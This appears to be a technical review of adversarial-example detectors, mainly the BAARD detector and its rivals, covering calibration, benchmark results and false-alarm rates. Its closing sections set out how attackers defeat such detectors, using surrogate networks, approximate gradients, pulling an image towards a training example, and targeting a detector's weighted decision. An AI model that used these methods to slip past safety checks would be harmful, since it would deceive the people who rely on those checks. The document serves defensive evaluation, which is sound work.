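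In 2023, Chang and colleagues repeated the test with the new scores over a wide range of APGD budgets. Either S1 or S2 alone was enough to detect the L∞ attacks. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, S1 rose with the budget while S3 became misleading, so the two cover different strengths of attack. Chang and colleagues found the combination effective across the range and concluded that no single stage covers every case. However, they compared each check alone with all three together and didn't remove one check at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether BAARD needs both S1 and S2.

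### Thresholds from clean data

A defender can set a threshold without attack examples. By default, BAARD's 2021 local check rejects an input only if it scores higher than all n clean examples of the predicted class. A new clean input has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring that high, so the false positive rate is fixed by n rather than chosen by the defender.

Conformal prediction, which Deep k-Nearest Neighbors also uses, lets the defender choose the rate. With a calibration set of n clean examples, the conformal p-value of a new input is

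p = (1 + number of calibration examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 3 of 99 calibration images score at least as high as the input, p is 4%. A clean input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the false positive rate doesn't exceed the chosen level.

*ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies the method to language models that detect phishing, notes that calibration sets a threshold with few false alarms but doesn't change the order of the scores. A check with an AUC of 66% therefore has the same AUC after calibration.

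Calibration also can't separate inputs with identical scores. Such ties limit the threshold choices for BAARD's 2021 output check, which counts how many of 100 neighbours have the predicted label. If 1% of clean inputs have fewer than 90 such neighbours and another 4% have exactly 90, the defender can reject 1% or 5% of clean inputs, but not 2%.

The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) examines how much the actual false positive rate varies between sets. With a target of 2% and 100 calibration images, the actual rate is between about 0.4% and 4.7% nine times in ten. With 1,000 images, the range narrows to between 1.3% and 2.8%. Separate thresholds for each class therefore make the rate less predictable, since 1,000 images divided among ten classes leave only 100 for each threshold. But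 a single threshold for all classes could reject far too many images of an unusually varied class.

### Combining the checks without attacks

Once each check gives a p-value, a defender can combine the checks without fitting a regression to attacks. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, do this for the layers of a neural network, using clean data only:

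1. At each layer, find the input's k nearest neighbours and count how many belong to each class. A fixed formula sets k, so nobody has to tune it on attacks.
2. Compare these counts with those of clean inputs that have the same predicted label.
3. Convert the difference into a p-value, the share of those clean inputs that differ at least as much.
4. Combine the p-values of all layers.
5. Repeat the procedure for every class that could be the true one.

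The comparison in step 2 uses

T = Σ kᵢ ln(kᵢ / (k πᵢ)),

where kᵢ is the number of neighbours from class i and πᵢ is that class's usual share. Suppose that clean inputs labelled "3" usually have 90% threes, 5% fours and 5% other digits among their neighbours. An input with 9 threes and 1 four has a T of 0.7, while an altered four with 4 threes and 6 fours has a T of 11.7.

The final score is

ln(highest combined p-value for any other class / combined p-value for the predicted class).

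BAARD's first two checks measure only how odd an altered four is among the threes. This score also rises if the image looks like a typical four, a part of the premise that BAARD doesn't use.

Fisher's method, one of two ways Raghuram and colleagues consider to combine the p-values, adds up their logarithms. If three checks give p-values of 4%, 10% and 20%, separate thresholds of 1.7% each, for a total false positive rate of 5%, would accept the input. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 2.7%, which is below 5%, so it would reject the input.

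Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent. In the extreme case where all three always gave the same p-value, a Fisher test with a nominal rate of 5% would reject 12% of clean inputs. BAARD's global and local checks both use the same latent features to measure how far an input is from the predicted class, so they are probably far from independent. Raghuram and colleagues' other method, the harmonic mean, is designed for dependent tests. It gives 7.5% in the example because it depends mostly on the smallest p-value.

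Dependence among the p-values is less of a problem if the defender treats the combined p-value as a score and sets the final threshold on clean inputs, as Raghuram and colleagues do. The dependence may still make the score less effective, but it no longer causes extra false alarms.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), which deals with inputs unlike the training data, combines conformal p-values from several tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. With three checks and a target of 5%, the procedure rejects an input if the smallest p-value is at most 1.7%, the two smallest are at most 3.3%, or all three are at most 5%. It would reject an input with three p-values of 4%, which a threshold of 1.7% on each check would accept.

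Raghuram and colleagues also tested a version that treats the scores from all layers as a single point and measures its distance from the points for clean inputs. The same idea might solve BAARD's problem with S3. A high S1 together with an unusually low S3 could be rare among clean images, even though a weighted sum would count the low S3 as evidence that the image is clean.

Doing without attack examples didn't seem to hurt detection much in their 2020 experiments. Against CW and PGD, their detector almost always did better than LID and the Mahalanobis detector, both of which had trained on attacks. The Mahalanobis detector was better at finding images from outside the training data, but it had trained on outliers from the same sources as the test images.

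### How attack-agnostic are these detectors?

In 2023, Chang and colleagues tuned BAARD's number of neighbours and sample size on APGD at the smallest budgets that fooled the classifier at least 95% of the time. Their benchmark also includes APGD at those budgets. This overlap probably has little effect on the results, because performance was stable over most of the range they tried. The regression's dependence on attacks is more serious, because its weights determine how much each check counts. Replacing the regression with one of the p-value methods would remove that dependence.

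In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) use the term "attack-agnostic" unusually carefully. They record which parts of a network an input activates and turn the record into a graph, with the network's weights on the links. They then train a second network to classify these graphs as clean or adversarial. When trained on all six of their attacks on CIFAR-10, this second network was at least 99.75% accurate on each. They call this "multi-attack robustness" rather than attack-agnostic detection, because the detector was trained on examples of every attack in the test.

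They also trained the detector on three attacks that use the network's gradients and tested it on three that don't. Accuracy was 98.3% on each, and between 96.7% and 100% when the two groups were swapped. These tests were probably easy, because the L∞ budget went up to 0.3, at which BAARD's simple local check already had an AUC of 97% in 2021. The published percentages are also consistent with a test set of 30 clean and 30 attacked images, which would be too small to measure a false positive rate of 1%.

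An intermediate case is SAEgis, a detector for models that answer questions about images, introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026). It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal values as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. Training the autoencoder to reconstruct those values requires no attacked images. SAEgis then uses 800 clean images and 100 attacked ones to select the 256 features that respond more strongly to the attacks. For a new image, it counts how many of these features are active in each part of the image and averages the counts. The threshold is the 98% quantile of this average on 100 other clean images.

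The designers had also tried the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which MagNet uses and which needs no attack examples, but it was almost the same for clean and attacked images. Selecting features with attacks made the detector work, but also made it depend on those attacks. On one set of photographs, SAEgis caught 95% of images altered by M-Attack when it had selected its features with M-Attack, but only 35% when it had selected them with an older attack. The clean threshold still kept false alarms to about 3 in 100 clean images, but the features no longer identified the attack reliably.

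After calibration on everyday photographs with a target of rejecting 2% of clean images, SAEgis rejected about 41% of clean medical images in one test. Every threshold in this section has this weakness, including conformal ones, because each depends on new clean inputs resembling those used for calibration.

| Detector | Set with attack examples | Set with clean data alone |
|---|---|---|
| BAARD, 2021 | Number of neighbours | Scores, thresholds |
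| BAARD, 2023 | Number of neighbours, sample size, weights | Scores, threshold for a 5% false positive rate |
| Raghuram and colleagues | Nothing | Scores, p-values, threshold |
| SAEgis | Layers, choice of 256 features | Autoencoder, threshold |
| NeuroTrace | The graph classifier | The classifier it protects |

### Can weak checks make a strong detector?

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, argued that combining weak defences is not enough to make a strong one. They studied three combinations and found that none was much harder to beat than its components for an attacker who knew about the defence. One combination had three detectors and rejected an input if any of them did, the same rule as BAARD's 2021 version. Examples designed to fool one detector often fooled another, so the three checks weren't independent.

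Chang and colleagues cite this work as a criticism of feature squeezing, a rival detector, but the argument applies to BAARD too. They defend BAARD by arguing that its stages examine different things: individual features, the distance to the predicted class, and the classifier's output. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because feature squeezing also combines different tests. It compares the classifier's output on an image with its outputs on two simplified copies. One copy has fewer colours, which removes small changes to many pixels, and the other is smoothed, which removes large changes to a few.

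SAEgis provides some evidence that adding a weak component can help if it differs enough from the others, at least against attackers who ignore the detector. On medical images altered by M-Attack, with features selected using the older attack, an early layer detected 83%, a middle layer 56% and a late layer 30%. Adding the middle layer to the early one lowered detection to 79%, while adding the late layer instead raised it to 90%, presumably because the late layer responded to images that the early one missed.

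An attacker who knows the detector is harder to stop, because combining checks then helps only if passing one makes another harder to pass. This isn't necessarily true of BAARD's checks. An altered four whose latent features closely match those of a typical training three passes every check, because no feature is extreme, the nearest threes are close, and the classifier's output agrees with its outputs on those neighbours. The attacker can therefore aim for a single target, but still has to reach it within the perturbation budget.

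## What the detectors catch when the attacker ignores them

An attacker who doesn't know about the detector only needs the classifier to label an altered four as, say, a three. They have no reason to make the picture resemble a typical training three, so whether it also passes the detector is a matter of luck.

### The BAARD benchmark

Chang and colleagues tested the 2023 version of BAARD in this grey-box setting against six other detectors. They drew 1,000 images to attack, and another 1,000 to validate the detectors, from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images that the classifier labelled correctly. They repeated the experiment five times.

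The attacks were APGD at two perturbation budgets and CW. The "low" budget is the smallest at which APGD fooled the classifier at least 95% of the time. On MNIST this was 0.22 under L∞ and 4.0 under L2, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.01 and 0.3. The "high" budget is at least twice as large and leaves visible traces, but a person can still recognise the true label.

One of the six rivals is LID. The other five check whether the classifier's response is stable when the input changes:

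- **Feature squeezing** (2017) compares the classifier's outputs on the image and its simplified copies.
- **Region-based classification** (2017) classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote.
- **Odds** (2019) adds noise and measures how much the network's latent outputs change.
- **ML-LOO** (2020) masks one feature at a time, records how much each one matters at several layers, and looks for patterns typical of attacks.
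- **The positive-negative detector** (2022) uses a classifier trained on images and their colour negatives, and assumes that an attack can't fool it on both.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The first number is the AUC and the second is the TPR at 5% FPR, both in percent.

| Detector | L∞, low | L∞, high | L2, low | L2, high | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAARD | 81.6 / 35.4 | 100 / 100 | 70.2 / 16.4 | 99.2 / 96.1 | 89.0 / 85.2 |
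| Feature squeezing | 95.7 / 75.7 | 70.7 / 24.7 | 95.1 / 78.8 | 82.5 / 42.5 | 90.7 / 6.9 |
| Region-based | 49.6 / 4.7 | 54.8 / 0 | 55.9 / 12.1 | 54.7 / 0 | 99.4 / 98.5 |
| Odds | 98.0 / 95.2 | 67.4 / 0.2 | 97.2 / 95.5 | 80.9 / 2.6 | 96.1 / 83.1 |
| ML-LOO | 67.0 / 28.0 | 99.6 / 98.9 | 58.6 / 16.8 | 99.2 / 97.5 | 66.4 / 10.8 |
| Positive-negative | 76.6 / 18.1 | 54.2 / 7.5 | 75.4 / 17.0 | 58.1 / 9.7 | 66.8 / 10.8 |
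| LID | 82.2 / 44.0 | 99.2 / 96.5 | 63.4 / 22.3 | 98.7 / 94.2 | 40.7 / 13.0 |

At 5% FPR, BAARD misses almost two in three attacks at the low L∞ budget, despite an AUC of 81.6%, and five in six at the low L2 budget, where its AUC is 70.2%. These detection rates are close to what we'd expect if the attack raised every image's score by the same small amount. If clean and attacked images' scores followed normal distributions of equal width, those AUCs would correspond to TPRs of 35.5% and 18.5%.

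On CW, by contrast, BAARD catches 85% of the attacks, whereas an AUC of 89.0% would correspond to a TPR of 54% under the same assumption. It gives most CW images a clearly suspicious score, but the rest get scores about as normal as those of clean images, or more normal. Choosing between BAARD and feature squeezing by AUC would favor the latter, which has a slightly higher AUC on CW (90.7%) but catches only 6.9% of the attacks at this threshold.

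### Small changes and large ones

The low L2 budget is probably the case that matters most on CIFAR-10. It is already enough to fool the classifier, so an attacker who doesn't know about the detector has little reason to use a larger budget and leave visible traces. Chang and colleagues describe this case as an outlier, where most detectors are weak.

Feature squeezing and Odds do far better here, catching 79% and 95% of the attacks. At high budgets, however, Odds catches only 0.2% of attacks under L∞ and 2.6% under L2, which is less than the 5% of clean images it rejects. The attacked images must therefore be more stable under noise than most clean ones. This resembles the reversal of BAARD's output check. A strong attack moves the image so far into the wrong class that a little noise no longer changes the result.

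Chang and colleagues overstate the weakness of feature squeezing and Odds when they say that both completely fail on large changes because they are tuned for small ones. On MNIST, Odds caught 100% of attacks at the high L∞ budget and 79.5% at the high L2 budget, compared with 92.8% and 82.6% for BAARD. Odds also did better than BAARD at both low budgets (97.8% against 84.4%, and 81.4% against 61.2%) and about as well against CW.

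BAARD's average TPR over all ten image tests was 73%, compared with 71% for Odds, so its main advantage is that it never failed completely. Its lowest TPR was 16.4%, while the lowest for each of the other six detectors was between 0% and 11%. Chang and colleagues call BAARD the most versatile detector they tested, which seems fair if "versatile" means avoiding complete failures. They also report that it is much faster than LID, Odds and ML-LOO.

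On CIFAR-10, BAARD and Odds miss mostly different attacks, so a defender might want to run both, with stricter thresholds to limit false alarms. Chang and colleagues did not test this combination.

The benchmark may also understate false alarms because it leaves out the clean images that the classifier gets wrong. BAARD would probably reject many of these because they fit their predicted label poorly. A defender might welcome some of those rejections, but they would still raise the share of clean inputs rejected.

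### Support vector machines and decision trees

Five of the six competing detectors work only on images or neural networks, so on tabular data Chang and colleagues could compare BAARD only with region-based classification. They attacked support vector machines (SVMs) with PGD and decision trees with the decision-tree attack. Again, the AUC comes first and the TPR at 5% FPR second.

| Data and attack | BAARD | Region-based |
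|---|---|---|
| Banknote, PGD, low | 96.5 / 87.0 | 79.7 / 46.0 |
| Banknote, PGD, high | 100 / 100 | 99.0 / 100 |
| Banknote, decision-tree attack | 95.9 / 89.9 | 86.4 / 63.4 |
| Breast Cancer, PGD, low | 77.7 / 21.8 | 65.0 / 0 |
| Breast Cancer, PGD, high | 52.0 / 7.6 | 75.2 / 0 |
| Breast Cancer, decision-tree attack | 96.8 / 85.8 | 97.2 / 82.6 |

BAARD's results against the decision-tree attack are surprisingly good, even though this attack makes very small changes. The global and local checks may account for most of the detections, because the output check often fails on fully grown trees, and the default settings used here usually let trees grow fully.

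The detectors fail most clearly on Breast Cancer, a small table of tumour measurements. The larger PGD budget made the attack harder to detect, the opposite of its effect on images. This may be because the stronger attack moves a tumour's measurements into the middle of the other class, where they satisfy all three checks. The figures are also rough, because there are only a hundred or so clean test inputs and a 5% FPR depends on about half a dozen of them.

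### The comparison with MagNet

BAARD's strongest rival in the 2021 experiments was MagNet, which rejects inputs that its autoencoders reproduce badly and tries to repair the rest. Chang and colleagues found the two about equally good on images. On tabular data, BAARD had the higher average accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the changes to CIFAR-10 images were tiny, all five defences did poorly, except feature squeezing on one of the two networks.

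These averages depend heavily on the choice of budgets, which were 0.063, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5 under L∞. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey, and a budget of 1 allows any picture. The two largest budgets can therefore change a picture so much that it may no longer match its true label, which favours detectors that are good at spotting large changes.

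Chang and colleagues also set the two detectors' thresholds differently, MagNet's for a false positive rate of 0.1% and BAARD's from quantiles of its own scores. They left MagNet out of the 2023 benchmark, so we can't tell from it whether the rebuilt BAARD is better than its closest competitor from 2021.

### Sixty false alarms for every attack

Suppose a service receives 100,000 inputs and one in 1,000 is an attack. BAARD's TPR on MNIST at the high L2 budget is 82.6%, so it would catch about 83 of the 100 attacks. It would also reject 5% of the 99,900 clean inputs, or 4,995, which is about 60 false alarms for each attack it catches. At the low L2 budget on CIFAR-10, where the TPR is 16.4%, there would be about 305 false alarms for each attack it catches.

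Raising the TPR hardly helps, because even a detector that caught every attack would raise 50 false alarms per attack. To have no more false alarms than detections at a TPR of 82.6%, the defender would need an FPR of about 0.08%. A test with 1,000 clean images can't measure a rate that low, since fewer than one of them would be expected to score above the threshold.

Whether 60 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a rejection. A phone app can ask the user to take another photo, but a hospital that sends each rejected scan to a specialist would soon stop using the detector.

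Testing whole batches doesn't avoid the problem. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, only about 5% of batches of 50 contain any attack, and nearly all of those contain just one. The batch test USAD caught only about a third of batches in which ten of the 50 inputs were attacks. Zhou and colleagues intend it as a monitor that triggers other defences or human inspection, which suits a burst of attacks better than a low, steady rate.

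Published results rarely cover the low false positive rates that would matter here. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) is a partial exception, since it measures the area under the curve only up to an FPR of 20% and also reports detection at 10% and 1%. At 1%, the MNIST example would still produce 12 false alarms per detected attack, even if the TPR stayed at 82.6%.

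### Other detectors fitted on clean data

Some other attack-agnostic detectors are also worse at catching small changes. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues reported overall AUCs of 94.9% on CIFAR-10, 89.7% on CIFAR-100 and 94.6% on SVHN (photographed house numbers) for their detector based on low-variance directions and curvature. The eight individual SVHN results actually average 97.9%. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was at least 99.9% for the three attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255, but 94% for CW, 85% for DeepFool and 82.5% for an attack that changes a single pixel. On CIFAR-100, it fell to 73% for DeepFool.

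Cheng and colleagues also attacked one network and used the resulting images against another. Their detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, to 91.4%, while versions of LID and the Mahalanobis detector trained on attacks against the protected network reached 72% and 74%. This is encouraging for a defender who expects attackers to use a substitute model. Their detector again did worst on DeepFool, with an AUC of 59%, although DeepFool's small changes often fail to fool a second network.

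Rojas trains ten small "student" networks to reproduce the features that a larger "teacher" network computes for clean images. On an unusual input, the students' outputs should differ from the teacher's and from one another, and the detector's score adds the two differences. On MNIST and SVHN, the score for FGSM images crossed the threshold before the classifier's accuracy fell much. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it crossed the threshold only at a budget between 8/255 and 16/255, when accuracy had already dropped. A detector based on an image generator was very good at small budgets but worse at large ones, as Odds was in the BAARD benchmark.

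The method of Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, copes better with small changes. It works as follows:

1. Average the latent features of clean images in each class.
2. Project the input's features and these class averages onto 16 random directions, and note which average is closest to the input.
3. Repeat with new random directions, eight times in all.
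4. Reject the input if too few of the eight results agree.

On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the method had an AUC of 95% against CW and 96% against PGD. Drenkow and colleagues justify it with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that random projections roughly preserve distances if there are enough directions, so a clean image should stay closest to the same class average in every projection. But the lemma applies equally to attacked images, and it gives no meaningful guarantee for ten class averages and only 16 directions.

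The method seems to work because the projections distort distances. A little distortion can change which of two class averages is closer to an input, but only when the input is almost equally far from both. The detector therefore catches inputs that lie between classes, where a minimal attack tends to leave them. This would also explain why more directions, which distort distances less, made detection worse. With 128 directions, the AUC against CW fell from 95% to 87%.

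Detection was weaker in harder tests. On mini-ImageNet, with more projections and 2,000 clean images for calibration, the AUC was between 74% and 79% for the five attacks that optimise their changes. When Drenkow and colleagues chose in advance which wrong label the attacks should aim for on CIFAR-10, the AUC fell from 96% to 86% for PGD and from 95.5% to 52% for FGSM.

### Detectors from 2026

Some newer detectors don't use the classifier. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP's image and text features to compare an image with ten captions, such as "An image with high-frequency noise". It learns how the ten similarities usually vary from 200 clean images, and combines the similarities into one score. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, a simpler version without captions had an AUC of 94% for FGSM and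 89% for PGD, but only 66% for CW and 67% for DeepFool. Adding the captions improved detection, but CW and DeepFool remained the hardest attacks to detect.

This detector needs no attack examples to run, but Krakover and colleagues seem to have used some to design it. They left out a caption similar in meaning to the others because it separated clean and attacked images poorly, which they could not have learned from clean images alone.

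*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) detects inputs that make a model work in an unusual way. It was built mainly to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. With the settings from its backdoor experiments, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 98% for PGD and 97% for AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The AUC for FGSM was only 88%, even though FGSM was one of the easiest attacks for Cheng and colleagues' detector.

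Training a detector on attacks may still be worthwhile if it also works against other attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of 97.5% to 99.7% against CW for detectors trained on CW, using three CLIP-style models. Detectors trained on PGD instead had AUCs of 92% to 97% against CW. That loss is modest, and the results are well above those of several clean-only detectors against CW, though on different data and networks.

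Stability tests also remain in use. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) slides a mask across the image, much as ML-LOO masks its input, and measures how the classifier's confidence varies. For medical images, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds random noise and checks how much the prediction changes. The paper reports better accuracy and fewer false alarms than the Mahalanobis detector on all three networks tested. Because Odds did so badly at high budgets on CIFAR-10, I'd want to see such a method tested over a wide range of budgets before relying on it.

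The 2018 Mahalanobis detector is still hard to beat on some data. Rojas found it clearly the strongest of the detectors compared on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although it had trained on FGSM examples and the students had not. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, the detector caught 98% of ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at 5% FPR, while a threshold on the classifier's confidence caught none.

### Why these results don't give a ranking

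The experiments differ in almost everything that affects the result:

| Detector | Data and classifier | Attack strength | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAARD | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L∞ from 0.01, L2 from 0.3 | AUC; TPR at 5% FPR |
| Cheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | L∞ of 0.031, L2 of 1; AutoAttack at 0.3 | AUC |
| Drenkow and colleagues | CIFAR-10, three networks | Published settings for each attack | AUC, successful attacks only |
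| Rojas | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L∞ from 0.016 to 0.25 | Area under the curve up to 20% FPR |
| Krakover and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet, four networks | L∞ of 0.031 | AUC |
| Zhou and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L∞ of 0.016 in the main comparison | Share of batches detected |

Against L∞ attacks, Cheng and colleagues' detector has an AUC of 99.9%, and BAARD has an AUC of 81.6% at its low perturbation budget. These results don't show that Cheng and colleagues' detector is better, because it was tested at three times that budget, and BAARD's AUC also reaches 100% when the budget is high enough.

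The same detector can get very different results in different tests. LID's AUC against CW on CIFAR-10 was 99% in Ma and colleagues' own tests in 2018, but 41% in the BAARD benchmark. When it was refitted on clean data only, its AUC was 66% in Cheng and colleagues' tests and 54% in Drenkow and colleagues'. The amount of clean data matters too. Drenkow and colleagues first gave the Mahalanobis detector only 400 clean images, and its AUC against PGD was 55%. With ten times as many, it was 86%, which means that much of the lead Drenkow and colleagues' own method had in the first comparison came from the shortage of data.

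Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas list the detection rates of their 2025 method in the same table as other detectors' AUCs, although the two are different measures. Their detection rate also counts every altered image, whether or not it fooled the classifier. The classifier was still 63% accurate under the FGSM attack they describe on CIFAR-10, so most of the images behind the reported 100% detection rate for FGSM may not have fooled it.

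## BAARD under white-box attack

An attacker who knows about BAARD can search for an altered four that the classifier labels a three and that also lies close enough to the training threes to pass the detector. Chang and colleagues ran one such attack on the 2021 version of BAARD and a different one on the 2023 version. Both times they concluded that BAARD was robust, but weaknesses in the attacks could explain much of that result.

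### What a white-box test needs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defenders have fully specified the defence, and is limited only by the agreed threat model, such as the perturbation budget. If the defenders then change the defence, they need to test it against a new attack. We can therefore learn little from the 2021 test about the 2023 version of BAARD, in which all three checks and the rule for combining them are different.

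An attack also needs an objective, the quantity it tries to raise or lower at each step. A grey-box attack usually uses the classifier's loss, but a white-box attack's objective must also include the detector. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) adds that the objective should be consistent, so that a better value always means a stronger attack.

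The attack on MagNet by Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, is a good example. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ_classifier + d · ℓ_detector.

The classifier term stops falling once the wrong label leads by a small margin, so the attack gains nothing from increasing that lead further. The detector term is the amount by which the detector's score exceeds its threshold, or zero if the input passes. Carlini and Wagner also searched for good values of c and d instead of fixing them in advance.

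Some detectors contain steps without a useful gradient. A plain accept-or-reject decision is one, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the decision the same. Attackers have several ways around this:

- They can run the real step but use the gradient of a similar, smooth function. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
- They can train a neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate the detector, and use the surrogate's gradient.
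- They can pick an example that already passes the detector and draw the input towards it.
- They can use a search method that needs only the system's outputs.

Chang and colleagues used a surrogate in 2021 and drew the input towards an example in 2023.

Finally, an evaluation must count an attack as successful only if the altered input stays within the budget, fools the classifier and passes the detector. In their November 2026 tests, Vashagh and Razavi-Far started only from images that the classifier labelled correctly, kept 1,000 attacked images that reached their target label, and checked that each one respected the budget. Their bypass rate leaves out attacks that didn't fool the classifier, so they also reported how often the attack did fool it, which was at least 96.4% of the time.

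### The 2021 test: a neural network in place of BAARD

In 2021, Chang and colleagues trained a neural network as a surrogate for BAARD and maximised

ℓ(x, y) − β · σ(D(x)),

where ℓ is the classifier's loss for the true label y, D is the surrogate's score, σ squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the weight of the detector. They set β to zero as long as the classifier labelled the input correctly, so the attack first fooled the classifier and only then tried to lower the detector's score.

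This objective is inconsistent. The classifier's loss has no upper limit, while the detector term can never exceed β. If β is 1, an altered four with a loss of 5 and a surrogate score of 0.1 gets a value of 4.9, and would probably pass. Another with a loss of 10 and a surrogate score of 0.99 gets 9.0. The objective ranks the second image higher, although the detector would almost certainly reject it. A larger β would help, but σ causes a separate problem because it flattens at high scores. Its slope at a score of 0.99 is about 25 times smaller than at 0.5, so the attack gets little guidance on the images that most need to change.

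The surrogate is another weak point. If it imitates BAARD poorly, the attack may fool the surrogate but fail against BAARD. Chang and colleagues plotted the combined accuracy of classifier and detector for both BAARD and the surrogate. A wide gap between the curves would be a sign that the surrogate is a poor imitation, not that BAARD is robust. A weak attack would also raise the combined accuracy.

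The 2021 paper then appears to name BAARD by mistake when giving results for MagNet. It gives BAARD's accuracy under an adaptive attack as 1% on MNIST at ε = 2.25 and 0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.45, but cites an attack on MagNet that came out more than three years before BAARD. Carlini and Wagner reported that this attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST digits with an average L2 change of 2.25, and on 100% of CIFAR images with an average change of 0.45.

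The corrected sentence supports the preceding claim that BAARD is more robust than MagNet. The comparison is still unfair to MagNet, because 2.25 is an average, not a limit. Many of the digits, perhaps half, needed a larger change, so MagNet's accuracy at a strict budget of 2.25 would have been well above 1%. The two attacks also differed in quality, since Carlini and Wagner designed theirs for MagNet and ran it for 10,000 steps with a consistent objective.

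### The 2023 test: drawing the image towards a training example

For the 2023 version, Chang and colleagues considered adding a separate loss for each of the three checks but decided against it. Their stated reasons are that none of the checks is differentiable and that approximate gradients tend to fail when an objective contains several non-differentiable terms.

The first of these reasons is too strong. In a targeted attack the wrong label is fixed, so S1 is the largest of a set of z-scores with known means and standard deviations. It has a gradient almost everywhere, although only one feature contributes to that gradient at any given input. S2 is an average of angles to a few neighbouring training examples, and it also changes smoothly except where the set of neighbours changes.

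S3 does cause trouble for the attacker. In the earlier example, the classifier gave an altered four a 0.97 probability of being a three, while its neighbours averaged 0.05. As long as the neighbours stay the same, following the gradient of S3 would lower the 0.97 towards 0.05 and undo the attack. The attacker has to move the image until its neighbours are threes, and the gradient contains no information about how to do that. Drawing the image towards a real three is therefore a sensible way to attack this check.

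The attack has two steps:

1. Find the image's nearest neighbour in the training data, using the same features as BAARD. Call it x_target. (It must belong to another class, or the attack would have no reason to change the label.)
2. Change the image x within the budget to maximise −ℓ(f(x), f(x_target)) − c · ℓ(x, x_target), where ℓ is now the mean squared error and f is the classifier's output.

The first term makes the classifier respond to the image as it does to the training example. This should fool the classifier and lower S3, because the output won't be more confident than it is for real data. The second term makes the image itself resemble the training example, which should lower S1 and S2. The constant c balances the two terms, and Chang and colleagues set it to 1.

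They report that the attack fooled the classifier and could get past S1 or S3, but not all the stages together, and conclude that BAARD is robust to it under both norms. The evidence is four plots, with budgets of up to 1 (L∞) and 10 (L2) on MNIST, and up to 0.3 (L∞) and 4 (L2) on CIFAR-10. Each plot shows the AUC of the three checks and of BAARD as a whole, along with the classifier's accuracy. The paper gives no table of these values.

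### Why the 2023 attack may have been too weak

The choice of x_target is questionable, because the training three closest to a given four is likely to be an odd one, perhaps with few other threes around it. Suppose the attack matches its latent features perfectly, and the next four threes are all at an angular distance of 0.15. S2 is the average of the five smallest distances, so it would be 0.12, the same as for the altered four in the earlier example and four times the score of the genuine three. On CIFAR-10, BAARD's random sample also has only a one in five chance of including x_target, and S2 would be even higher without it. This may be why Chang and colleagues list S1 and S3 as beatable but not S2. An attacker could instead pick a three from a crowded region that BAARD accepts easily, or try several targets and keep the best result.

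The second term also seems to compare pixels. The published formula uses the images themselves, and with a budget of 8 and c = 100 the altered image became indistinguishable from the target. But for images, BAARD computes S1 and S2 from latent features. Tramèr and colleagues recommend matching latent features directly, by making the altered image produce the same values at an inner layer as a natural image of the wrong class. This should need a much smaller budget than making the images look alike, because a small change in pixels can change latent features a lot.

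If the second term does compare pixels, c = 1 gives it very little weight. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is at a Euclidean distance of 10 from its target and the L2 budget is 0.3. The attack can at best reduce that distance to 9.7, which lowers the mean squared error over 3,072 values by about 0.002. Changing the classifier's output from "frog" with probability 1 to "ship" with probability 1 lowers the mean squared error over ten probabilities by 0.2, a hundred times as much. The attack would therefore mainly change the output until it matched closely, and do little about S1 and S2 before then.

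An attacker can try several values of c. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running several attacks and counting the most successful one for each image. If c = 1 and c = 100 each beat the system on 30% of images, an attacker who tries both will succeed on 30% to 60% of them, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

The objective also leaves out the logistic regression that makes BAARD's final decision. Because the regression adds up the scores, the attacker doesn't need to pass each check separately. Suppose BAARD rejects an input when S1 + 20 × S2 + 0.5 × S3 is above 10 (the weights are invented). An image with scores of 5, 0.12 and 9 has a total of 11.9, and BAARD rejects it. If the attacker lowers only S3, to 1, the total is 7.9 and the image passes. An attack on the weighted sum would find the passing combination of scores that is easiest to reach for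 each image, whereas the 2023 attack can find a passing combination of this kind only by accident.

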